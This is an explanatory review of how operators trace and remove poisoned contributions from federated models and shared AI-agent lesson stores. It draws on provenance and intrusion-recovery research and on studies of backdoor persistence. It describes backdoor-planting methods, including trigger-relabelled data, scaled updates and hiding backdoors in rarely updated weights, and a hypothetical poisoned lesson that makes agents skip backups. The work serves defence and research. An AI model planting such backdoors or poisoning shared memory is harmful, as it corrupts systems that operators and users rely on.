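# Removing poisoned contributions after discovery: federated models and shared agent lessons

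## Two kinds of shared learning and what it means to remove a contribution

Some machine-learning systems learn from many contributors. A phone keyboard can improve its word suggestions by learning from the typing of thousands of people, and a company's coding assistants can pick up working habits from each other. Any contributor can supply something harmful, and operators often discover it only after it has mixed with what everyone else supplied. They then have to remove what the contributor supplied as well as block the contributor.

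This problem takes different forms in federated learning and in shared lesson stores. In federated learning, many clients, such as phones, compute changes to a model on their own data, and a server combines the changes into one global model. Each contribution becomes a small adjustment to millions of numerical weights. In a shared lesson store, AI agents (language models that carry out tasks with tools) save what they have learned as text or code for other agents to read. An operator can delete a lesson as easily as a file, which is easier than removing a contribution from a model's weights. But deleting a bad lesson may not remove all its effects, because other agents may already have written new lessons based on it.

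### One round of federated learning

McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, proposed federated learning at Google as a way to train on photos and typed text that never leave people's phones. Training proceeds in rounds, and Cao, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *FedRecover*, divide a round into three steps. First the server sends the current global model, $w_t$, to the clients or to a sample of them. Each client $i$ then computes an update $g_t^i$ from its own data. In the simplest version this is a gradient, the direction in which changing the weights would raise the client's error fastest. Finally the server averages the updates, giving more say to clients with more data, and moves the model the opposite way:

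$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|D_i|}{|D|}\, g_t^i$$

Here $|D_i|$ is the number of training examples client $i$ holds, $|D|$ is the total over all clients, and $\eta$ is the learning rate, which sets the step size. Other averaging rules exist, such as taking the median update for each weight.

A malicious client is a fake participant or a real device that an attacker has taken over, and it need not follow the training procedure. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018) assumes that the attacker chooses the client's data, its training settings and the weights it finally submits, and can change any of these from round to round. Some attackers want the model to perform badly overall. Others plant a backdoor, which makes the model give the attacker's output for inputs that carry a chosen trigger and handle other inputs normally. For example,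 a backdoored image classifier might label every car with a racing stripe as a bird. To plant a backdoor, the client can copy its training examples, add the trigger to the copies, relabel them with the attacker's answer and train on both the originals and the copies. It then scales up its update to outweigh the honest ones in the average.

The server can't undo a malicious client's influence by keeping that client's terms and subtracting them later, even though each update enters the formula as a separate term. Honest clients compute their later updates from a model that the malicious client has already shifted, so its influence is in those updates too. Take a model with a single weight that starts at 0, and a learning rate of 0.5. An honest client's data fit a weight of 1, so its gradient is $w - 1$. A malicious client M, with the same amount of data, takes part only in the first round and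 sends −5. The average update is −3, so the weight moves to 1.5, and M's share of that is 1.25. In the second round the honest client trains alone. Its gradient is now 0.5, which moves the weight back to 1.25. Subtracting M's share leaves 0, but without M the weight would have gone to 0.5 and then to 0.75.

Subtracting a contribution would also require a record of it, but McMahan and colleagues, who designed federated learning, saw no reason to store updates once the server had applied them. Many systems also use secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that shows the server only the combined result. Bagdasaryan and colleagues note that this stops the server from tracing a suspicious update to its sender. Going back to an earlier model is also difficult. Cao and colleagues point out that detection methods need to see a client's updates for some time before they can decide whether the client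 is malicious, and even then the server does not know in which round the attack began.

### From a session to a shared lesson

A lesson starts as a session, in which an agent attempts a task and leaves a log of what it did. *ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes a procedure in which a language model reads the log after the task ends and judges, without an answer key, whether the attempt succeeded. The system then extracts a few short items, strategies from successes and pitfalls from failures, each with a title, a one-sentence description and the advice itself. It stores these items, and when a new task arrives, it uses a similarity search to find the most relevant ones and adds them to the agent's instructions. On WebArena, a benchmark of web-browsing tasks, this raised the success rate of Gemini 2.5 Flash from 40.5% to 48.8% without changing the model's weights. Although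 the language model judges whether the attempt succeeded, no step checks whether the advice drawn from it is true.

A shared lesson store is a collection that many agents write to and read from. GitHub (2026) built one for its Copilot coding agents. In its example, an agent reviewing a code change notices that a version number must match in three files. It saves a subject, the fact, the three file locations as citations, and a reason. The next agent to start work on the same repository, perhaps for a different person, gets the most recent lessons in its prompt, with an instruction to check the citations before relying on the lessons. According to GitHub's documentation, only sessions of users with write access can create lessons, and the system deletes any that go unused for 28 days. Successful use may restart the 28 days, so expiry removes lessons that agents ignore but does little against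 a bad lesson that agents keep following.

Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Others, Acting for You*, pool lessons across users who each have their own agent and history. After a session, a language model first edits the user's own collection. A second step uses the accepted edits to determine how to change the shared pool. In web-browsing tests with four different models, the share of steps that agents got right was 2.35 to 4.10 percentage points higher when they could draw on the pool than when they had only their own user's lessons. Deleting a lesson from the user's own collection does not necessarily delete it from the pool, so it can remain available to everyone else.

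Both of those editing steps are forms of consolidation, in which a language model condenses or merges records into a shorter lesson. Anthropic's *Dreams*, a feature in research preview, does this for whole stores. It reads an existing store and up to 100 past sessions, then writes a new store with duplicates merged, stale entries replaced and new observations added. The old store stays as it was, so the operator can go back to it. Consolidation can also produce a skill, which is a procedure or script that agents load and follow. *SkillClaw* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested a system in which an agent revised the shared skills each night using that day's sessions from eight users, and every user's agent had the accepted versions the next morning.

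Any lesson that a model produced wholly or partly from earlier lessons is a derived lesson. Derived lessons are where deletion stops being simple.

### A bad lesson and its three descendants

Suppose a company's agents share a store, and contributor M writes lesson *m*: "the staging database needs no backup before a migration". (A staging database belongs to the test copy of a live system, and a migration changes its structure.) In session *s*, an honest agent learns that the migration scripts must run in numbered order. While writing this up after the session, it retrieves *m* and saves lesson *a*: on staging, skip the backup and run the scripts in order. Consolidation later merges *a* with a clean lesson *k* (restart the background workers after a migration) to produce summary *b*, a short guide to staging migrations. Another agent turns *b* into a skill, the script *c*.

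*m* + *s* → *a*  
*a* + *k* → *b*  
*b* → *c*

Then somebody exposes *m*. Deleting it takes a moment, but what should happen to *a*, *b* and *c*?

Half of *a* is sound, and so is most of *b*. The script, *c*, is harder to trace because the damage is a missing command, so it may not contain any words from *m*. A search for "backup" would probably find *a* and *b* but miss *c*, the only one of the three that acts on a database directly. If the operator leaves *c* in place, the next migration will run without a backup. If the operator deletes all three, the company will lose what the honest agent learned about the order of the scripts, unless someone kept the log of *s*.

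### The clean counterfactual

In principle, both fields aim to leave the system as it would have been had the contributor never taken part (the clean counterfactual). The survey *Federated Unlearning in Edge Networks* (2026) defines success as a model that performs as closely as possible to one retrained from scratch without the removed data. *Rethinking Federated Unlearning via the Lens of Memorization* (2026) compares the outputs of the unlearned and retrained models. Neither definition requires identical weights, which is sensible because the random choice of clients in each round already makes two honest training runs produce different weights.

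Yao, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting Without Restarting*, give a formal version for a single running agent. The agent takes in observations one after another and ends in a state $R_T$. At some step an item $z$ enters, which the agent must later forget. Now imagine a twin that receives the same observations with only $z$ cut out, and call its final state $R_T^{-z}$. An unlearning operation $U$ is exact if

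$$U(R_T, z) = R_T^{-z}$$

When the model picks its words partly at random, exact equality can't be expected, so Yao and colleagues require only that the future behaviour of the cleaned agent and the twin differ by at most a small amount ε.

In the example, the twin store holds *k* along with a new *a* written from *s* alone, a new *b* made from *k* and the new *a*, and a script generated from the new *b*. Whether the new script takes a backup depends on what the model does when no lesson mentions backups. It most likely takes one, but the definition doesn't guarantee it, because the clean counterfactual only removes M's influence.

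It also assumes that *m* did not affect *s*. In the example, *m* came in only when the agent wrote up its session. Had *m* been in the prompt from the start, as it would be in most of the systems above, the agent might have acted differently during the session, and *s* would then be contaminated too. Yao and colleagues can prove their method exact only if every other observation is reproducible and the agent has caused no lasting external effects. Many agents sharing one store over several months will seldom meet those conditions.

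Consolidation adds a further difficulty because the same records can yield different lessons. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, took 19 puzzles that GPT-5.4 solved every time without any stored lessons, and had it consolidate lessons from the correct solutions. When it processed all the solutions in one pass, it still solved every puzzle afterwards. When it updated the lessons after each puzzle, accuracy had fallen to 52.6% by the tenth round. The two runs differed only in their update schedule. So a range of stores could have existed without M, some much better than others, and a repaired store can reasonably aim only to fall somewhere inside that range.

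### Five tasks

Getting from an exposed contributor to something like the clean counterfactual takes five tasks, and a system that does one well can do another badly. The first task is detection, in which somebody identifies the root, the contribution or entry where tracing begins. Everything that follows assumes this has been done.

The next step is to find what the root affected. In federated learning, this includes every global model since M's first round and every honest update that a client computed from one of them. In a lesson store, tracing the effects depends on what the system recorded. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) separates three relations that are easily confused: whether an agent had *m* in its prompt, whether the text of *a* is a reworking of *m*, and whether *a* would have come out differently without *m*. A log can show the first, but Wang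 and colleagues hold that the third has to be inferred, for example by running the step again with *m* left out. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) recommends recording an entry's lineage before deleting anything, since a hasty deletion can destroy the evidence needed to find the descendants. Its measure of a complete recovery covers only the descendants that somebody discovered.

The third task is removal. In a store, this can mean withdrawing an entry so that no agent can retrieve it, whether or not it is erased. A trained model has no equivalent way to disable one client's contribution, and the methods researchers have developed since 2020 mostly retrain the model or approximate retraining.

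Rebuilding what was useful is a separate task from removing the poison, and at least for agents it seems to be harder. *MemSecBench* (2026), a benchmark of poisoned agent memory, scores the two separately. When poisoning had succeeded, agents removed the malicious content in 86.3% of cases but kept the harmless memory intact in only 62.5%. They did both in 56.1% of cases, so in roughly three cases out of ten they removed the poison but damaged harmless memory too. *MemoRepair* (Zhao, Dai and colleagues, 2026) builds its repair system around this separation. The system first withdraws every affected entry, then builds replacements and returns to service only those that pass a test.

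That test is the fifth task, and searching for the offending words is a poor way to do it. In one experiment, Yao and colleagues redacted a user preference that an agent was supposed to forget. The agent never produced the forbidden text again, but it still acted on the preference in 80% of episodes because its earlier summary had paraphrased the preference. A meaningful check of script *c* would be to run it against a disposable database and then look for a backup.

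## 1979 to 2011: Undoing a bad record and what was computed from it

The problem with lessons *a*, *b* and *c* is older than language models. Reasoning programs in the 1970s stored conclusions that depended on other conclusions, and had to revise them when a premise turned out to be wrong. Databases and operating systems later had the same problem, but with an attacker involved. Their designers worked out how to trace everything a bad record had touched, then found that tracing alone marks far too much for removal.

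### Beliefs stored with their reasons

A truth maintenance system is a module that tracks which beliefs a reasoning program still has grounds to hold. Jon Doyle developed the idea at MIT and published the full account in 1979. His earlier one-page summary, *Truth Maintenance Systems For Problem Solving* (1977), describes the basic operation of attaching a justification to each fact, typically the beliefs from which the program derived it. When a belief changes, the system rechecks whether everything that depends on it still has support. Doyle later argued that the method would apply to anything a system computes from something else, not only to beliefs.

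Lessons fit that description, with each lesson's inputs as its justification. Withdrawing *m* leaves *a* without support, then *b*, then *c*, while *s* and *k* stay. If *b* had a second justification that did not involve *a*, both *b* and *c* would survive. The system marks unsupported beliefs as out of use but doesn't delete them, so if *m* later proved correct, *a*, *b* and *c* could return without anyone deriving them again.

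Suppose an agent later revises *a* after reading *b*, so that the support becomes circular, with each lesson among the other's justifications. A program that checked only whether a lesson still had some justification would keep both after *m* was removed. McAllester (1990), in the survey *Truth Maintenance*, therefore requires that tracing a belief's justifications backwards never reaches the same belief twice and always ends in premises.

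Doyle also let a belief depend on the absence of another. A program might hold "back up before a migration" as long as it has no belief to the contrary. Adding *m* would suspend that belief and withdrawing *m* would restore it, so removing a bad record can restore good ones. A lesson store that records only what each agent read can't do this. If *m* discouraged an agent from writing a lesson about backups, the store has no such lesson to restore.

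McAllester also describes a variant that Johan de Kleer published in 1986. It stores with each belief the smallest sets of premises that are enough to derive it. If *b* needs both *a* and *k*, its only set is {*m*, *s*, *k*}. If either would do, it has two sets, {*m*, *s*} and {*k*}. To find out whether a belief still holds without *m*, the program strikes out every set containing *m* and checks whether any remain. This makes questions quick to answer, but the number of sets can grow exponentially with the size of the problem. Recomputing support from scratch for each question takes only linear time when the rules have a simple form. McAllester concludes that the stored sets are worth using only where they stay few and small.

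### Honest transactions that read bad data

A truth maintenance system gets its justifications from the reasoning program, which reports each inference as it makes it. A database receives transactions (groups of reads and writes that take effect together) without such reports, and two of them may be connected only because one read what the other wrote. Paul Ammann, Sushil Jajodia and Peng Liu addressed this problem in 2002 for the case where a malicious transaction has already taken effect and honest users have kept working.

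Suppose a part costs 100 and a customer has a balance of 1,000. Four transactions follow.

| Transaction | Reads | Writes |
|---|---|---|
| T1, malicious | nothing | price = 10 |
| T2, honest order for five parts | price | order total = 50 |
| T3, honest payment | order total, balance | balance = 950 |
| T4, honest change of address | nothing | delivery address |

Undoing T1 alone restores the price to 100 but leaves the other damage in place. The customer still has five parts for 50. T2 and T3 ran correctly, but their results are wrong because they read bad data.

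The log shows which transactions these are. An honest transaction is affected if it read a value whose last writer was malicious or already affected. T2 read a price that T1 wrote, and T3 then read a total that T2 wrote, so both are affected. T4 read neither value, so it is not. Repair restores every damaged item to its last clean value. T2 and T3 can then run again, giving a total of 500 and a balance of 500. If another honest transaction had set the price to 105 between T1 and T2 without reading the old price, the 105 would be clean, so T2 would be unaffected and the repair would have to keep the 105.

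Ordinary database logs don't support this. They are designed for crash recovery, so they record writes but not reads, and operators purge them to save space. Writes alone don't connect T1 to the customer's balance. Recovering from an attack requires a log of both reads and writes from before the attack onward, which can be so large that scanning it keeps the database out of service for a long time. Ammann, Jajodia and Liu gave some repair algorithms that stop the database and others that let it keep accepting new transactions.

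Tracing reads can also flag transactions that don't need to be undone. Suppose a malicious transaction adds 100 to an account holding 200, and an honest deposit of 20 then reads 300 and writes 320. The deposit is affected by the rule above. But it would have added 20 to any balance, so subtracting the false 100 gives the right answer, 220, without undoing the deposit. Algorithms that rewrite the transaction history can save honest work like this, provided they have some information about what the transactions do beyond what they read and wrote.

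### An algebra for joint and alternative sources

The condition "if either would do" has come up twice, and a list of sources can't express it. *Provenance Semirings* (Green, Karvounarakis and Tannen, 2007) gave database provenance a notation that can. Each input gets a variable. The notation multiplies the variables of inputs that a query uses together, and adds the terms for different routes to the same result. (A semiring is a set with an addition and a multiplication that follow most of the usual rules but need not allow subtraction.) Green and Tannen's later overview, *The Semiring Framework for Database Provenance*, describes these as the two ways of using data, joint and alternative.

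An agent wrote lesson *a* from *m* and *s* together, so its provenance is $m \cdot s$. If *b* needs both *a* and *k*, then

$$b = a \cdot k = m \cdot s \cdot k$$

and setting $m$ to 0 makes the whole product 0. Lesson *b* has to go. If either *a* or *k* would have been enough to produce *b*, then

$$b = a + k = m \cdot s + k$$

and setting $m$ to 0 leaves $k$. Lesson *b* survives on *k*. A plain list of sources gives *m*, *s* and *k* in both cases and so can't tell an operator which of the two situations applies.

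Green and colleagues show the same thing happening in an ordinary query. Two of its output rows draw on the same two input rows, $r$ and $t$. The first output row has provenance $2r^2 + rt$, meaning the query can produce it in three ways, two of which use $r$ twice and one of which uses $r$ with $t$. The second has provenance $2t^2 + rt$. If $r$ turns out to be untrustworthy, setting it to 0 eliminates the first output row and leaves the second with $2t^2$.

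This notation makes precise a distinction that matters for every repair method. An entry is *reachable* from a root if a chain of influence edges leads from the root to it, which means that the root's variable appears in the entry's polynomial. An entry *depends* on the root if it could not have come out as it did without the root. For a database row, that means the polynomial becomes 0 when the root's variable is set to 0. In the second version of the example, *b* is reachable from *m* but does not depend on it. As long as the record of edges is complete, withdrawing every reachable entry removes every dependent one, but it also removes some good entries.

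The polynomial also needs computing only once. Green and colleagues proved that running a query on variables and substituting values later gives the same result as running it on those values directly. Substituting numbers of copies, with $r = 5$ and $t = 1$, turns $2r^2 + rt$ into 55, the number of times the row appears. Substituting 0 for a withdrawn source gives the result after its deletion. A store could therefore save each entry's polynomial when it creates the entry, before anyone suspects a contributor, and make the substitution whenever someone identifies a root. In slides from the same year, Green and colleagues list deletion and trust conditions as their reasons for studying provenance in a system through which independent parties share data.

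The plus sign needs caution with written lessons. A database gets exactly the same row whether it derives it from *k* alone or from *m* and *s*, but a model may write a different summary from different sources. If a model wrote *b* with both *a* and *k* in its prompt, and the advice to skip the backup came from *a*, deleting *a* leaves that advice in *b*, even if the model could have written a good summary from *k* alone. The record for *b* should therefore be a product. A sum is right when, for example, two agents independently arrive at the same lesson and the store keeps one copy.

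### Retro: rerunning only what changed

A polynomial shows whether a result survives, but often the surviving result has different content, like the order total above, and needs recomputing. *Intrusion Recovery Using Selective Re-execution* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2010) automated the recomputing for a whole Linux machine. Its system, Retro, logs the requests that programs make to the operating system, such as reading a file or starting another program, and uses regular snapshots of the file system. The log and snapshots form an action history graph. The graph's objects are files and running programs, and its actions record what each program read and wrote, in time order.

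Repair goes as follows:

1. The administrator identifies the intrusion point, for example the attacker's network connection.
2. Retro restores the files that this action changed and replaces the action with one that does nothing.
3. It moves forward to the next action that touched a restored file. If the action wrote to the file, Retro repeats the write, which preserves legitimate changes.
4. If the action read from the file, Retro compares what it would read now with what it read originally. When the two match, Retro skips the action. When they differ, it restores whatever the action changed and runs it again.
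5. It continues until no actions remain.

The comparison in step 4 separates dependent actions from reachable ones. Kim and colleagues use the example of an attacker, Eve, who adds an account to the password file. When Alice, an honest user, later logs in, the login program searches the whole file, so her session is reachable from Eve's change. Retro reruns only the search. The search returns the same entry for Alice as before, so Retro can keep the rest of her session.

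How much work the comparison saves depends on the attack. Kim and colleagues left a machine open to intruders for three weeks and repaired it after one of them changed the administrator's password. With the comparison, Retro had to repair 4 files and 1 running program, compared with 274 files and 430 running programs without it. In another test, they replaced the machine's remote login program with a malicious version, and Retro had to repair 303 files and 530 running programs with or without the comparison. Every later session had gone through the malicious program, so everything reachable from it did depend on it.

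Taser, an earlier recovery system, has no such check and rolls back everything that an attack's data flowed into. Kim and colleagues compared Taser with Retro on the six scenarios that Taser's designers had used. When Taser followed every kind of dependency, it undid legitimate work in all six. Its designers had added looser settings that ignore some kinds of dependency, and the loosest missed part of the attack in four scenarios. Retro repaired all six without either error, though it needed a person's help in two.

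Six of the ten scenarios in the evaluation needed no human input. In two others, the administrator had to confirm that a conflicting login belonged to the attacker. In the remaining two, a user had to redo work by hand because Retro can't rerun the computer at the other end of a network connection. Retro also can't undo what people have already seen, so if a listing on Alice's screen would have looked different without the attack, it emails her the differences.

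Retro's overhead comes mostly from recording. On a website for submitting conference papers, under the load of the last half hour before a deadline, it slowed the server by 35% and would have produced about 4 GB of logs a day. The slowdown almost disappeared when the logging had a spare processor core. Programs that make requests constantly, such as a continuous rebuild of the Linux kernel, slowed by 89 to 127% and generated 100 to 150 GB a day. Repair was fast when the damage was small. Undoing one bad line in a log file took 0.3 seconds, and 4.7 seconds when the history was 10,000 times longer.

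### Warp: repairing a website with many users

Retro needs an administrator to find the intrusion point, and it repairs only one machine. In *Intrusion Recovery for Database-backed Web Applications* (2011), Chandra, Kim and colleagues extended Retro to websites, where one user's contribution reaches others through a shared database. This setting is closer to a shared lesson store. Their system, Warp, lets the administrator supply a patch for a security hole instead of finding the intrusion point. Warp then reruns past requests on the patched code. Requests that behave as before did not exploit the hole, but any that behave differently may have, so Warp repairs whatever followed from them.

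Warp records web requests, database queries and what users typed and clicked. The database keeps old versions of every row. Warp divides tables into partitions, for instance by page title, so that when one wiki page changes, it doesn't have to rerun queries about the others. When Warp can't tell from a query which partitions the query reads, it assumes the query reads all of them. If an attack ran inside a user's browser, Warp opens a copy of the browser on the server, loads the cleaned page and repeats the user's typing and clicks.

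Chandra and colleagues tested Warp on MediaWiki, the software behind Wikipedia, with 100 users and six scenarios. Five were attacks that exploited software flaws, and one was an administrator's mistake with permissions. Warp repaired all six. Four users had to settle conflicts by hand, three of them after an attack that had tricked people into clicking on an invisible copy of the wiki. Warp's recording reduced the number of pages the server could handle by 24 to 27% and used 2 to 3.2 GB of storage a day under continuous full load.

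Repair time depended mainly on how much work was affected. In one attack with 5,000 users, Warp reran 14 of 50,011 page visits and finished in 48 seconds, compared with almost two and a half hours of server time for the original workload. In an attack that tricked users into working under the attacker's account, Warp had to rerun every page visit in a workload of 100 users. That took 1,645 seconds, over nine times as long as the original workload. Chandra and colleagues attributed much of this to their prototype being unoptimised, but selective replay can take longer than starting again when the contamination is widespread.

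Legitimate work done on top of the attacker's content was harder to save. In another test, eight users edited pages that an attack had altered. Warp removed the attacker's text and reapplied all the users' edits when the attack had only added text. When the attack had replaced the whole page, all eight users had to decide what to do themselves, because their edits made no sense on the original. An agent's session that ran with *m* in its prompt may resemble either case, and the log alone isn't enough to tell which.

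### Logged reads and repeatable steps

All these methods need a complete record of what each step read. The record must go back far enough, and the attacker must not be able to change it. Retro deletes old logs when space runs out, so an intruder who stays quiet until then can escape full repair. Keeping an accurate record is still difficult on busy systems. *Ancora* (2025), a recovery system for web applications, starts from the problem of tracing a file or database change to one malicious request while many others are running.

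A language model's writing step only partly weakens this assumption, because a log can show which lessons were in the prompt but not which of them shaped the result. Retro can isolate Alice's line in the password file, and Warp can usually work out from a query which part of a table it reads. A prompt has no such structure, so it is safest to assume, as Warp does when it can't tell, that the step read everything. The log then marks everything reachable from the root, though much of that may not depend on the root at all.

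The assumption that computation is repeatable holds less well when a model writes the lessons. If Retro reruns a step that the attack did not influence, the step produces the same output as before, so everything that read that output can stay and the repair stops spreading. Suppose lesson *d* drew only on the part of *a* about running scripts in order. If a model rewrites *a* from *s* alone, it will probably word that part differently, even though *m* did not influence it. The input to *d* then fails an exact comparison with the old text, so the repair spreads to *d* and everything derived from it.

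Ordinary programs have a mild form of this problem. After Retro removed Eve's account, rerunning the command that had created Alice's would have given Alice a different user number, and her entire session would have had to run again. Kim and colleagues changed the procedure to try the old number first. Warp records the results of functions that return random values or the current time, and reuses them during repair. Where this fails, Chandra and colleagues promise only that Warp will reach one of the possible repaired states, which will be free of the attack's effects but may differ in unrelated ways.

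Saved results can also be reused for a language model call if its prompt has not changed, but this doesn't help with calls that had *m* in their prompts. The saved output of such a call is the contaminated lesson itself, and calling the model again without *m* produces new text that nobody has checked. This is one reason MemoRepair tests its replacements before returning them to service.

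## 2018 to 2026: Backdoors in federated models that fade and backdoors that last

A federated server usually has no log of what each client sent and no access to the clients' data, so it can't rerun its history as Retro and Warp do. It may not need to, because honest clients keep training the model after an attacker leaves, and their updates tend to overwrite a backdoor. If this always happened quickly, an operator could block a malicious client and wait. Early experiments made that look plausible, but since 2022 researchers have built attacks whose backdoors survive hundreds of rounds of honest training.

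### One malicious submission

In 2018 Bagdasaryan and colleagues measured how backdoors fade on two tasks. The first was classifying small photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset into ten classes, with 100 clients. The second was predicting the next word in Reddit posts, with each of about 83,000 users as a client. In the simplest test, the server ran five honest rounds, selected a malicious client once, and then ran 95 more honest rounds. The attack success rate jumped to almost 100% after the malicious submission and then gradually declined. Accuracy on ordinary inputs didn't change.

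How quickly a backdoor faded depended on the trigger. In the word task, the attacker wanted a chosen word to follow a certain opening phrase. Backdoors faded sooner when the phrase was common or the chosen word was rare, though even a weak word backdoor kept working for more than 20 rounds. In the image task, a backdoor for cars in front of a striped wall held up better than one for green cars. Bagdasaryan and colleagues suggested that honest clients' data contain common phrases and images much like green cars, so honest training keeps correcting the model on those but not on rare triggers.

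How long a backdoor lasted also depended on when the attacker planted it. Early in training, honest clients all teach the model the same common patterns, so their combined update is large and overwrites the backdoor. Once the model is close to its final accuracy, honest updates reflect the quirks of each client's data and mostly cancel out. Backdoors planted after round 1,000 tended to last a long time. This is a problem for operators because a model already in use has usually reached that later stage.

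### A one-weight model of fading

The earlier single-weight example can also show why honest training removes a contribution that nobody has identified. As before, the weight starts at 0, the learning rate $\eta$ is 0.5, and the honest gradient is $w - 1$, from the loss $\tfrac{1}{2}(w-1)^2$. To keep the arithmetic simple, the server now subtracts $\eta$ times the sum of the gradients instead of their average. A malicious client sends a gradient of −4 in round 1 and then leaves.

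| After round | Weight without the attack | Weight with the attack | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 1.75 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 0.875 | 1.375 | 0.5 |

Both runs approach 1, and the gap between them halves each round. The attacker's influence fades because the honest loss has only one lowest point.

How quickly it disappears depends on how much the honest data depend on the weight. Let the honest loss be $\tfrac{h}{2}(w-1)^2$, where the curvature $h$ sets how steeply the honest clients' error rises as the weight moves away from 1. The gradient becomes $h(w-1)$, and subtracting one run from the other gives the gap $d$:

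$$d_{t+1} = (1 - \eta h)\, d_t$$

The table uses $h = 1$. With $h = 0.01$, the gap shrinks by only 0.5% a round, and about 61% of it remains after 100 rounds. With $h = 0$, the honest clients' updates don't move the weight, so the gap never shrinks.

Suppose the backdoor works as long as the gap exceeds 0.5. With $h = 0.01$, a gap of 2.0 takes 277 rounds to shrink to 0.5. Doubling the attacker's initial push adds about 138 rounds, whereas with $h = 1$ it would add just one. An attacker therefore gains more by choosing a weight that honest clients rarely touch than by pushing harder. Raising the honest clients' learning rate $\eta$ from 0.5 to 1 cuts the 277 rounds to 138.

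Many of the weights in Bagdasaryan and colleagues' word-prediction model are rarely updated. Word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words, make up 94% of the weights, and each client changes only the embeddings of words in its own data. If the trigger phrase is rare, most rounds don't change the relevant weights the attacker set.

The one-weight model is only an illustration. A real network has millions of weights that affect each other, and the attack success rate is not proportional to any single gap. More importantly, a network's honest loss has many low points, and the model may still have the backdoor at some of them. Honest clients can then train the model to high accuracy without removing the backdoor.

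### Measuring how long a backdoor lasts

Zhang, Panda and colleagues (2022), in *Neurotoxin*, introduced a measure called lifespan. Dai and Li (2023), in *Chameleon*, give a tidier formula for it:

$$L(\gamma) = \max\{\,t : f(\theta_t, D) > \gamma\,\} - t_0$$

Here $t_0$ is the round in which the attacker stops, $\theta_t$ is the global model in round $t$, $D$ is a test set of inputs with the trigger, and $f$ is the attack success rate on that set. The threshold $\gamma$ is usually 50%. With that threshold, the lifespan is the number of rounds from $t_0$ to the last round in which the backdoor works on more than half of the test inputs. It includes any rounds in which the success rate falls below the threshold and later recovers, but not the rounds after the rate drops below it for good, even if the rate settles at 49%. The lifespan also can't be longer than the experiment.

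Zhang and colleagues tested an attack, also called Neurotoxin, that places the backdoor in weights that honest clients seldom change, the equivalent of a small $h$. They ran it on Reddit word prediction with norm clipping, a defence in which the server shrinks any update above a set size. The attack success rate stayed above 50% for 67 rounds after the attacker left, compared with 11 for an ordinary backdoor. When the trigger was one common word, which honest training should erase easily, the Neurotoxin backdoor lasted 122 rounds and the ordinary one 32.

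In one run with 100 clients per round, the attacker supplied only 150 of 300,000 updates, and the Neurotoxin backdoor still lasted 154 rounds. But Neurotoxin was more sensitive to random noise than the ordinary backdoor. When the server added a little noise to every weight, Neurotoxin's lifespan fell from 70 rounds to 41, while the ordinary backdoor's fell from 17 to 13. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to honest updates, which were already disturbing the ordinary backdoor's weights, so extra noise changed less there.

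Zhang and colleagues also measured the curvature of the attacker's loss, which indicates how much a given movement of the weights damages the backdoor. In the one-weight model, $h$ is instead the curvature of the honest clients' loss and sets how fast they move a weight. On CIFAR-10, the curvature of the attacker's loss was highest for the ordinary backdoor, which also had the shortest lifespan. A backdoor can thus last because honest training barely moves its weights, or because it still works after they have moved.

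Dai and Li tested which honest data erase a backdoor. They planted one that made a classifier label certain cars as birds, then removed one kind of image at a time from the honest clients' data. The backdoor lasted much longer without ordinary cars and faded sooner without birds, while removing other classes made little difference. The result for cars supports Bagdasaryan and colleagues' guess about green cars, but the result for birds means that some honest training helps preserve the backdoor. Chameleon exploits both effects by making the model represent triggered images more like the attacker's target class and less like their true class.

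How long the backdoor lasted depended heavily on choices the attacker doesn't control. On CIFAR-100, an image dataset with 100 classes, one backdoor lasted 661 rounds with norm clipping alone. Adding a further defence reduced this to between 72 and 150 rounds. Replacing ordinary averaging with FedProx, a training method designed for clients whose data differ, raised it to 1,522. FedProx discourages clients from moving far from the current global model, which may also slow the backdoor's removal. Dai and Li still expected honest training to erase every backdoor eventually.

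### Backdoors that outlast the experiment

The backdoors from two 2025 attacks showed no sign of fading in the runs that tested them. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SPA*, made the model's internal representation of triggered images resemble that of real images from the target class. Training by honest clients is then unlikely to undo the change, because the change resembles what the model has legitimately learned. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing the Effectiveness and Durability of Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning*, took nearly the opposite approach with an attack called EDBA. They adjusted the trigger during training to make the model's response to triggered inputs as different as possible from its response to clean ones, so that training on clean inputs would interfere little with the backdoor.

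In *STAIN-FL*, Kaur, Mohan and colleagues (2026) studied surveillance video instead of the benchmark photographs and text used in earlier work. Four agencies, one of them malicious, train a shared model to spot crimes and accidents. The backdoor makes the model classify dangerous events as normal in low light, a trigger that occurs naturally. As in Neurotoxin, the attacker changes the weights that get the least use.

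| Attack | Data | When the attacker took part | Defence | Persistence afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurotoxin, Zhang and colleagues | Reddit posts | at least 40 rounds, one client in each | norm clipping | above 50% for 67 rounds |
| Chameleon, Dai and Li | CIFAR-10 | 230 rounds from round 1,800 | norm clipping | above 50% for 1,106 or 264 rounds, depending on the trigger |
| SPA, Zhu and colleagues | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and German traffic signs | rounds 2,000 to 2,100, three clients selected at random | none in the main persistence test | above 90% for about 900 rounds, when the run ended |
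| EDBA, Wang and colleagues | CIFAR-10, split unevenly between clients | first 400 rounds | FLAME, which filters unusual updates and adds noise | stable for more than 1,000 rounds |
| STAIN-FL, Kaur and colleagues | UCF-Crime surveillance videos | intermittently from round 50 of 1,000 | none | above 25% in 336 later rounds on average |

These figures can't be used to rank the attacks, because the attackers had different amounts of access, and that alone can decide the outcome. Dai and Li let a malicious client take part in every round of the attack. Zhu and colleagues ran Chameleon with one malicious client, which the server happened to select about ten times in 100 rounds. Chameleon's success rate on CIFAR-10 was 49% when the attack ended, which is below the usual threshold, so its lifespan would have been zero.

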